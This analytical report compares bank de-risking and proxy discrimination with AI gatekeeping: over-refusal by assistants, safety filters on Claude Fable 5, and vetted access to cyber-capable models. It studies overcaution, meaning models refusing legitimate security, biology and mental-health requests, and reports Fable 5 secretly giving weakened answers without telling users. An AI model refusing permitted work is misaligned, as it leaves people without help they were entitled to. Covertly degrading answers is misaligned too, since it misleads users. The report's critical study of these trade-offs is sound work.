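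Multerer and colleagues treat the direct effect as unfair and the indirect effect as potentially acceptable, because account activity can be a legitimate sign of risk. But this distinction will not always protect innocent people. A model that ignored the shopkeeper's nationality and reacted only to the monthly transfers to his mother would still flag him. The researchers give the similar example of international students, who often have new accounts and receive money from abroad, a combination that international guidance treats as a warning sign.

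Real systems use proxies too. OCBC's model leaves out gender and ethnicity but includes country of residence and age. Age was the most influential of the 280 facts, and the model disproportionately flagged older customers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier for criminals to recruit, which would make age a useful signal. They do not report whether false positives were also more common among older customers, so it is hard to tell whether age is a useful signal or an unfair one.

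### Cheaper checks on individual customers

A language model could help a bank judge whether a payment makes sense for the person making it. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in two steps. Ordinary code first checks a customer's account for eight red flags based on guidance from Canada's financial intelligence unit. A model called Jev, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, then reads the results, the customer's profile and a summary of the account. It gives one probability that the customer's occupation is high-risk in itself and another that the customer is high-risk, and the system multiplies the two.

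In one comparison, a teacher had received a small transfer from abroad, and an unemployed customer had sent out five times as much money as came in. Counting red flags gave both the same rating, but JevRisk scored the teacher 0.002 and the unemployed customer 0.041. A system like this might have taken into account that Et-Talabi's transfer was only €100 and that he had a brother called Abdelhamid, if the bank had that information on file.

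JevRisk ranked a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a randomly chosen other customer 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for counting red flags. JevRisk was not trained on labelled customers, and a conventional model trained on 38,712 of them did better, at 95.7%. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 282 are high-risk, the same proportion as in the study, and it reviews the 500 with the highest scores. It would find about 139 of the high-risk customers with JevRisk and 106 by counting red flags. About 361 of the 500 people it reviewed using JevRisk would not be high-risk.

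Scoring all 195,789 customers in the dataset would cost about $9. In the worked example, the bank closed the shopkeeper's account because checks costing $250 left it losing $50 a year on him. If better scoring saved an analyst one hour a year on his account, at $60 an hour, the bank would make $10 a year by keeping him. The saving would have to come from staff time, because the software costs almost nothing to run. The low price also makes it easy to rescore every customer each night, which could create more work for analysts and more questions for customers.

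The evidence for JevRisk comes from synthetic customers, and the labels are a bank's own risk ratings, not proven cases of laundering. A model that matched these ratings perfectly would reproduce any excessive caution in them. Yang and colleagues withheld gender from Jev but did not test the system for bias, and they warn that the occupation question could act as a proxy for protected groups. For example, if immigrants in a city mostly work in restaurants and taxis, a model that rates those trades as risky will often rate immigrants as risky.

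### Dutch customers with foreign names

Dutch banks used to do too little to check for money laundering. ING in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021 each paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle cases over serious failures to prevent it. The Dutch central bank, DNB, then put banks through long repair programmes. Banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. By 2024, the eight banks in the audit had about 13,000 full-time staff working to prevent money laundering.

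This clearly shows that banks did more checking, but it is poor evidence that automation was the reason. The auditors attribute much of the increase to the repair programmes, and DNB accepts that it helped make banks risk-averse. At one large bank, the quality of reports fell during a burst of reporting, mostly because staff had used standard text with no real explanation. The auditors saw signs that deadlines agreed with DNB could cause such bursts. Software may have made it easier to produce so many reports, but the auditors did not examine that.

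The Algemene Rekenkamer also studied 217 reports from 2023 in which banks suspected money laundering, and found that 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding names. The auditors said this was well above the share of people with a migration background in the Netherlands. Some of the difference may be justified, because banks have to apply sanctions and lists of high-risk countries, and migrant workers may more often be victims of labour exploitation, which banks also report. The auditors could not tell whether these reasons explained the whole gap. They did not examine how banks selected customers, so the figure does not show whether people or software made the selections.

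Interviews with customers suggest that the checks did not closely follow risk. Restaurants, bars and hotels handle a lot of cash, which puts them at higher risk of money laundering, yet 70% of the 149 owners interviewed reported no checks. Mosques described frequent questions, including about transfers within the Netherlands with no apparent link to cash. Catholic and Protestant churches were by then mostly asked about changes to their boards. The auditors themselves approached the hospitality businesses, but religious groups took part voluntarily, so those with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk.

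In a 2024 survey for the finance ministry, 264 of 2,498 people said they had experienced discrimination by a bank or payment company in the previous two years, according to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. Of those, 47% had a non-western migration background. Like the American complaints, these answers cannot establish why a bank acted as it did.

The ING rulings are stronger evidence because the human rights institute looked at individual payments and found that names had triggered the extra checks. They show that at least one bank's checks used names as a proxy and caught innocent people. But the checks may have been simple name searches, so the rulings provide little evidence about machine learning. In May 2025 ING apologised for its part in the problem and promised to ask fewer questions. It admitted that it had overlooked customs such as using cash on religious holidays.

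Banks argue that the threat is real and the rules leave them little choice. DNB estimates that criminals move about €16 billion a year into the legal economy. A bank representative quoted in NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks* said that the checks take no account of ethnicity or religion, and that the European Commission and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, decide which countries are high-risk. The auditors agree that treating groups differently can be justified if the checks work and follow actual risk. But they found that nobody had established whether the checks work, so the banks don't yet have that justification.

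Banks may also be too confident that software is neutral. In DNB's *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025), a survey of 26 banks and 13 payment companies, many banks identified where discrimination might occur by looking at the balance between human judgement and automation. DNB objected that algorithms can be biased too, depending on their design and data. It also found that some banks wrongly assumed excluding a customer under the money-laundering law could never be discriminatory.

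### Where the evidence is thinner

The use of proxies has the best support among the ways automation could amplify exclusion. The ING rulings found this in practice, and the synthetic tests show how machine learning could do it too. The increase in checking is well documented, but pressure from supervisors explains the Dutch increase at least as well as software does. Shared tools, missing feedback and unexplained decisions could each plausibly amplify exclusion, but whether they do is still largely conjecture.

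Every Dutch bank has to use the same list of countries, so a customer with ties to a listed country can expect extra questions at any of them. Shared software could have a similar effect. Suppose five banks each refuse one innocent applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one innocent applicant in 100,000. If they use identical software and data, all five could refuse the same one in ten. Researchers have studied this problem among employers that share hiring software, but neither the Dutch audit nor the OCBC study measured how often banks refuse the same people.

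OCBC's system shows how missing feedback could matter. The bank retrains the model on analysts' decisions, labelling the customers they clear as innocent and those they confirm as mules. This corrects some errors. But if an analyst wrongly confirms someone, the model is trained on that mistake, and the bank may never discover it once the customer has gone. Statisticians call a related gap in the data selective labels. The mistake could also affect other people, because the model uses customers' links to anyone the bank has reported. If ING used such a system and wrongly reported Abdelhamid, his brother's score could rise. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

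Dutch banks might not hear about such mistakes from the authorities either. The country's financial intelligence unit gives them limited feedback and does not assess the quality of their reports. The auditors could not find out how many reports led to proof of money laundering. Without that information, neither a bank nor its software can determine whether the bank's reports about people with foreign names are right more or less often than its other reports.

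Poor explanations are a problem with or without AI. The auditors scored 647 Dutch reports from five larger banks from 1 to 6, and the banks' averages ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. Several banks often failed to explain why they had investigated the customer. JevRisk's red flags are easy to trace, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no reasons for Jev's final judgement. European law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but both JevRisk and OCBC's system leave the decision to an analyst, who may still rely heavily on the score.

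Language models could improve on this record, and OCBC's analysts said the written explanations helped them assess alerts more quickly. But when Zhang and colleagues tested three language models, they found that a common error in the explanations was to exaggerate how much a fact had contributed to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. The bank chose the most accurate model, which scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

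All 20 alerts in that test concerned confirmed money mules, and the model was instructed to list red flags and the reasons for them, so the test measured how well the model can make a case against guilty customers. A more useful test would include alerts about innocent customers, give only half of the analysts the written explanations, and count how many innocent people each half clears.

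## AI assistants that refuse legitimate requests

Banks use language models to check customers, but most people know these models as assistants that answer questions, write code and give advice. The companies that provide these assistants are gatekeepers too. When a model refuses a request it should have answered, this is called over-refusal. It resembles a bank's false positive, except that the user usually loses only one answer, not their account.

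### How a model comes to refuse

A provider's usage rules set out what people may not do with its model, and the provider trains the model to decline requests that break those rules and answer the rest. The model learns a tendency to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, rather than a list of banned topics, so it can also refuse harmless requests that closely resemble them. Some developers now train models to give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, instead of either helping fully or refusing.

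A provider can also put separate filters around the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Small AI systems called classifiers look for restricted biology in requests and answers. When a classifier finds any, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and notifies the user.

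A filter can block harmless requests even when the model behind it rarely refuses them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It also warns that the company's cybersecurity filters will continue to block some harmless uses as a precaution, and testing only the model would miss those refusals.

### What a refusal costs the provider

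A harmful answer can lead to government action against a provider. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. The model returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A provider whose model refuses to explain a blood test is unlikely to face similar action.

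But an AI provider that refuses requests may also lose customers it wanted to keep. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. The bank in the first section, by contrast, lost nothing by dropping the shopkeeper, because he was already unprofitable.

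In an invented example, a provider earns 5 cents by answering a biology question, and the answer has a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is 10 cents, so answering loses 5 cents on average. If refusing costs nothing, the provider refuses. But if one refused user in 200 cancels a subscription that would have brought in $20 of profit, refusing costs 10 cents on average and the provider does better to answer. The risk of losing customers can therefore partly substitute for a penalty for wrongful refusal, which banks mostly don't face. This deterrent is weaker if users don't pay for the service or if every other provider refuses the same question.

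### Where the parallel with a bank fails

An assistant's refusal affects one request, unlike the loss of a bank account, which disrupts every payment a customer makes. The user can often rephrase the question or try another model within a minute, so v, the user's benefit in the social sum, is often small for a single answer.

A bank also knows much more than an AI assistant does about the people it assesses. It has the shopkeeper's name and years of his transactions, and it can ask him for documents. An assistant may see only one message from a stranger, so checking each user individually is harder. Anthropic does, however, offer looser filters to professionals it has vetted.

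Some users cannot easily try again. An employer may allow only one assistant, and an unsupervised software agent may have nobody to rephrase its requests. Other users may not know that they need to try again. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026), which would at least let users know to look elsewhere.

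### Refusals in a student cyber-defence competition

People who defend computer systems have to understand attacks, so their questions often look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refuse such questions. The 2,390 prompts came from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

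The models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker can use them. It was 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading activity logs. The paper's text gives no counts by task, so the 43.8% could come from as few as 7 refusals in 16 prompts.

The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the prompts do not seem to be matched pairs. Judging by the percentages, the first group was just the 120 or so prompts that contained such a term. The students who wrote those prompts may also have been asking for riskier things.

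The terms also appeared in fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so they cannot explain most of the refusals. The researchers tested this by predicting which prompts the models had refused. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a predictor that used each prompt's whole meaning picked the refused one about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the security terms and claims of authorisation was right 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

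The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. A follow-up test suggests that the claim itself was partly responsible. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. The refusal rate reached 50% for prompts with both a claim and a security term, but judging by the other percentages, there were only about ten of these.

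### Were they refusals, and were the requests harmless?

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "I can't help". To check this method, three of them labelled 200 responses by hand. The search classed 50% as refusals, the majority vote of the labellers classed 35% as refusals, and the two methods agreed on 80% of the responses. So about 35 of the 100 responses flagged by the search were not refusals, and the search missed about five that were.

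The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this may not be true of the overall rate. The search flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the hand-checked sample must have contained a far higher share of apparent refusals. If the search made mistakes as often in the full set as in the sample, it wrongly counted about 4% of all responses as refusals and missed refusals in about another 4%, so correcting both errors would hardly change the overall rate.

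The comparisons between tasks are more doubtful because the search also counted as refusals any phrases warning that something was potentially malicious or open to misuse. Helpful answers about malware often include such warnings, so the search probably overstated the refusal rate for malware analysis, which was one of the highest.

The study also counts every prompt as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned competition. To train a team, one student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student was probably honest, but the program would work just as well for a criminal, and the model could not check who owned the network. A sensible provider might want its model to refuse a few of these requests, so not all of the 12.2% is over-refusal.

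### Refusal rates in 2026

The three models are now old, so their refusal rates are mainly of historical interest. In newer tests, the rates vary widely with the prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers three models that anyone can download, tested on a large sample of prompts from real users. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on harmless prompts, many of them written to look risky. *RefusalBench* (2026) focuses on biological research.

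| Prompts | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 English prompts from real users | Three downloadable models | 2.3% to 4.3% |
| XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts | Six models | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| FalseReject, a newer and harder set | The same six models | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| Legitimate biology research requests | All models in RefusalBench | 20.0% on average, over 50% for three models |

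The first row may include some harmful prompts, so some of those refusals were probably right. The last two rows use difficult prompts, so they do not show how often a typical user is refused, though the last row may be closer to a biologist's everyday experience. In RefusalBench, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests and only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to defend as caution.

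Average figures for Fable 5 can hide how often it turns away people in particular professions. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and security researchers complained that the filters stopped even simple code analysis, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*. Yet Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data showing no fallback to a weaker model in more than 95% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, while another found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All of these figures can be right, because most people rarely ask about either subject. World payment totals similarly hid the losses of Bosnian exporters.

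In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which cut fallbacks to a weaker model on biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. In September the company said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

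Catching more misuse sometimes means refusing more legitimate users, but not always. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate requests. OpenAI, which like Anthropic was testing its own models, reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer requests unnecessarily.

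### What refused users say

Refusal rates don't measure what happens to people after an assistant refuses them. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people who had used assistants for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had received a refusal themselves.

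Some of the refusals were plainly mistaken. One man remarked that alcohol made him more tired than it had when he was young, and the assistant replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt watched as well as unsupported. Another user asked about a prayer ritual and was told that the assistant could not break curses. She later switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which she found less deep but still somewhat helpful.

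Switching assistants did not solve every user's problem, because some had chosen an assistant in place of care they could not get or did not trust. One disabled woman was reluctant to call the crisis line that assistants often recommend, because she feared the police would visit. For users like her, v may be large even though they can easily switch to another assistant.

Other refusals look better in hindsight. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. Most of the professionals preferred a referral to a human because nobody could predict how a distressed person would take the assistant's advice. In the survey, participants rated the long-term effects of refusals at 4.07 and the short-term effects at 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. However,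 they were rating example scenarios that Tang and colleagues had drawn mainly from online complaints.

The wording of a refusal can make it worse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, which tends to blame the user. Even when the subject was suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals criticised the request. The researchers did not test how users react, but a woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said the first refusals she received had made her feel ashamed.

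These interviews are the best evidence here about real users whose requests were refused. They show that refusals can hurt people and that some people come to accept them. The sample is far too small and too dependent on volunteers to show how common either outcome is, or whether some groups are refused more often than others.

### Does the user's identity matter?

Researchers have mostly studied that last question with invented users. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small downloadable models to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

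One model, Qwen, never refused. The other, Gemma, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the man who said he was Black than the man who said he was White. It was slightly less likely to refuse the Singaporean. Since only one word of the introduction changed, the difference probably comes from the stated identity.

Most of these may not have been refusals in the usual sense. Only 38 of the 1,743 the researchers counted were explicit. The other 98% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a natural response to half a sentence. An evasion is no more useful to someone who needs an answer, but the cause may be confusion rather than excessive caution. The White profile received the most explicit refusals, with 15.

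Dialect had no consistent effect on how often Gemma evaded requests. The model gave 95 evasions to standard English prompts without an introduction, 116 to African American English and 16 to Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect sharply reduces refusals. That is true compared with the prompts that included an introduction, but standard English without one is a fairer baseline. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, and actual speakers might write quite differently.

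An earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which Haq and Saldías summarise, also added short biographies to questions. Three older models withheld information more often when the biography described someone who had less education, spoke less English or came from outside the United States. Both studies give reason to suspect that models treat real users unequally, but neither observed real users.

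In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) had five models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented people. Four of the models gave Black personas significantly more worry about other people's judgement than White ones, the opposite of the pattern among real patients in an earlier study. The study did not measure refusals, but an assistant that made such assumptions could give a woman poor advice while answering every question she asked. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about how real women feel or behave.

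### The people a refusal protects

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) varied the group that a request was about, not the person making it. They used 32,800 main prompts to ask three older models for hateful or demeaning text about 41 groups. The models refused more often when the target was Jews, Muslims, Mexicans or, in most cases, transgender people, and less often when it was men, Americans or Taoists.

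The models should have refused every request in this experiment, so no legitimate user lost anything. A higher refusal rate meant better protection for a group, and the unfairness fell on the groups that the models were more willing to write abuse about. Those people, like the shopkeeper's mother, are outside the system. They never sent a request, so they would not appear in any record of user satisfaction.

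The same is true of someone whose hospital is attacked with malware, or who catches a disease made in a laboratory. Anthropic defends its broad biology filter as a way to protect such people. Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, and skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The company knew that its filter would frustrate honest biologists, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

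The later 85% cut in fallbacks suggests that most of the biology questions blocked at launch were harmless. The launch filter may still have been the right choice. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a better filter, which would have denied Fable 5 to everyone. Zvi makes a similar point about the filters as a whole in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He estimates that they sent users to the older model about 5% of the time, and in his view the practical alternative was to use the older model all the time.

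How much a refusal protects anyone depends on whether the person refused can get the same help elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can use models without safeguards, so refusals mostly burden defenders. This is plausible for a program that tries default passwords, which a criminal could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give a would-be maker of biological weapons capabilities available nowhere else. If so, refusing that person prevents much more harm than refusing the student, and a provider has better reason to accept mistakes in its biology filter than in a filter for routine security work.

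## Advanced AI models offered only to approved users

OpenAI and Anthropic each have AI models that only approved customers can use, mostly because the models are very good at finding flaws in software and breaking in through them. This restriction is a closer parallel to a bank's refusal than a single unanswered question is, because the company assesses a person or organisation, asks for documents and can withdraw access later.

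On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that, according to OpenAI, researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, which runs many servers. Defenders write exploits to learn which flaws are serious, but a criminal with an ordinary account on a server could use the Linux ones to take complete control of it.

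### Who can apply and what they must prove

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Its lower tier loosens the safeguards for defensive work such as analysing malware, and its higher tier allows customers to develop exploits and simulate attacks. Anthropic divides its programme in a similar way, with a third tier for testing systems such as power grids. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* give these terms:

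| Tier | Who may apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Identity checks and a suitable use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Separate approval for advanced work, and again for GPT-6 Cyber | None given |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | A paid plan, identity or business checks and a description of the work | Two days |
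| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Staff background checks, secure devices and proof of expertise | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authority to test critical systems and a need that the tier below cannot meet | None |

The companies themselves decide whom to approve, except that Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion probably favours a company whose software runs on millions of computers over a clinic that wants to protect its own network.

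Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, its most capable cybersecurity model, with tighter safeguards than higher tiers have. A volunteer who maintains open-source software could therefore be using it within days. Access was much narrower in April 2026, when Anthropic offered the first Mythos model through Project Glasswing, a programme with nearly 50 partners. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

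Red Team Access is harder for small firms to get. A security-testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Without credentials of this kind, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. A new one-person firm could not meet those requirements, however honest its owner, although one credited discovery could be enough to qualify.

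OpenAI also protects itself by contract. The terms on its application form for organisations require a customer to cover other people's claims against OpenAI if someone misuses the customer's access in breach of the terms. In the bank's calculation from the first section, this reduces L, the size of the penalty, which makes OpenAI more willing to approve customers. But the promise protects OpenAI only up to the amount the customer can pay, so OpenAI has a reason to prefer large companies.

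### What happens after a refusal

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, and they keep any lower tier they have qualified for. Anthropic mentions appeals in its explanation of identity checks, but under the programme's own terms they can only reapply. An earlier version of those terms, from October 2026, listed reasons for rejecting an organisation, including work outside defence, military or police customers, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. The current version omits the list, so applicants know less about what to fix.

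OpenAI offers less help. Some applicants can repeat the identity check, but OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI admits that it removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher said he had been refused access. He had passed the identity check run by Persona, an outside company, but OpenAI told him that he was ineligible or that it could not verify him. A support employee replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Anthropic had approved him instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague on his team. He suspected a bug, because he had first applied through the organisation form by mistake.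 His case is poor evidence that OpenAI rejects independent researchers as a group, but it shows how hard it can be to correct a mistake.

Anthropic also uses Persona, so someone whose passport Persona cannot read might fail identity checks at both companies. That would be systemic rejection, in which every gatekeeper refuses the same person. The researcher did not experience this, since the two companies reached opposite decisions about him.

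Neither company gives the number of applications, approvals or refusals in its programme terms. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI refuses one independent researcher in 50 or one in two, or whether Anthropic refuses small firms more often than large ones.

### Who is left outside

Even a count of refusals would miss people who never apply. An independent researcher who reads that Daybreak Red accepts only organisations has no reason to apply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said in August that approved individuals could have either tier, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. OpenAI says a few may still have it as an exception.

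The difference between the tiers can be large. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced security requests, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

These requests were deliberately risky, so the figures do not describe ordinary defensive work. One was for a tool that would bypass a Mac's password prompts and decrypt cookies saved by the Chrome browser, which a thief could use to take over someone's accounts. A company has good reason not to build that for a stranger. But access is valuable to honest specialists. The technical chief of SpecterOps, a security firm that tested GPT-5.6-Cyber early, said the model took less than a day to finish some tasks that earlier models had failed to complete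 over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose that testimonial, so it may not be typical.

Hospitals can apply for the lower tiers, but a small hospital may have no staff who know how to use the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes protecting such places indirectly, by putting Mythos inside security products that hospitals and utilities already buy. The hospital receives a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask the model for an exploit. If the product works well and the hospital can afford it, the hospital may not need direct access.

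Small open-source projects are in a more awkward position, because large companies often depend on software that volunteers maintain. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access gives big companies a head start and leaves independent maintainers to deal with the flaws that automated tools find. A maintainer could receive dozens of reports without having access to the model that produced them.

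The companies have tried to reduce this problem by offering credits that pay for using their models. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But credits do not guarantee permission to use a model. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns maintainers, charities and infrastructure operators that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access.

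### Restrictions by country and nationality

Where an applicant lives can also keep them out. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. In another forum thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia reported about ten failed attempts to verify their identity with an ID card and passport, even though OpenAI lists the country as supported for its other services. The cause may have been technical, because another user there had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded on an iPhone or iPad.

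The US government imposed a much broader restriction on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. These export controls followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They also affected American users, including the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the government lifted the controls on both models at the end of June.

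The order applied to people based on their nationality, so a foreign researcher could not have escaped it by proving she was honest. Anthropic was obeying the government, which makes this case closer to a bank applying a sanctions rule than to ordinary de-risking. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so some restrictions that look like a company's own caution may partly reflect official pressure.

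### How a restriction can protect the people it excludes

Cyberattacks often harm people who neither supplied nor used the tools involved. If criminals used GPT-6 Cyber to break into Linux servers, they could shut down a hospital that had never heard of the model. The hospital is worse off without access to the model, but it could be much worse off if OpenAI gave everyone access.

This argument was strong when Mythos first appeared. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* because the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said in its account of expanding Glasswing that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built.

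Suppose a program used by hospitals has a serious flaw, and it takes 120 days from discovering the flaw to patch every hospital's computers. If a company releases a powerful model to everyone today, the program's maintainers and criminals might find the flaw at the same time, and hospitals would be exposed for 120 days. If only approved defenders get the model today, and criminals get an equally good one 180 days later, the defenders can finish patching 60 days before criminals have such a model.

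That works only if an approved defender examines the program. If none does, the maintainers and the criminals both find the flaw on day 180, when the equivalent model becomes available. The hospitals are still exposed for 120 days, but the exposure starts six months later. Giving the maintainers access on the first day would have prevented this if they had time to use it. The example therefore supports both keeping the model from the general public and admitting the maintainers of small projects quickly.

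### Whether attackers can use another model

The main alternative for someone refused access is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot take it back, and a user can often remove its safeguards. How long a restriction holds attackers back depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. An open-weight model will match GPT-6 Cyber in May 2027 if the gap is six months, or in November 2027 if it is a year.

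The gap between open and restricted models is hard to measure, because a model can match another on a benchmark without being as good at a real break-in. But if open models catch up, the restriction will only have delayed attackers. In the social sum from the first section, H′ (the harm that would happen anyway) starts low and rises as open models improve.

Criminals could also gain access through an approved customer. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or selling their access, and Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved customers do with its models to look for misuse. Without such safeguards, restricting access would achieve little, because one approved customer could sell logins to many attackers.

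If criminals switched to open models, the restrictions would be less effective but still useful. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, more than five times as many as a July study had managed with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A criminal with an open model as good as Sol could still do serious damage, but restricting GPT-6 Cyber would keep hundreds of other exploits out of reach, at least for a while.

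Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argued while the export controls were in force that they restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems. Nextgov reported at the time that Chinese open models were beginning to show cyber capabilities similar to those of the big American companies' models. Jenkins's claim is too strong if open models were still months behind, because the controls would then have restricted attackers too.

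### Telling a proportionate restriction from de-risking

A restriction is proportionate if it prevents enough harm to justify what honest people lose, and if the company couldn't admit more of them with about the same protection. It becomes de-risking when the company turns people away to avoid managing the risk they pose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions could both be partly proportionate and partly de-risking.

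The companies' application records could help separate the two. Suppose two independent researchers have each reported ten serious flaws and passed the identity check, but one lives in Germany and the other in Kenya. If OpenAI approved most applicants like the first and few like the second, it would need to show why the country mattered. One good reason could be that a government might force a researcher to hand over her login, which no document she sends can rule out. But OpenAI should have some evidence that this risk is higher in Kenya than in Germany.

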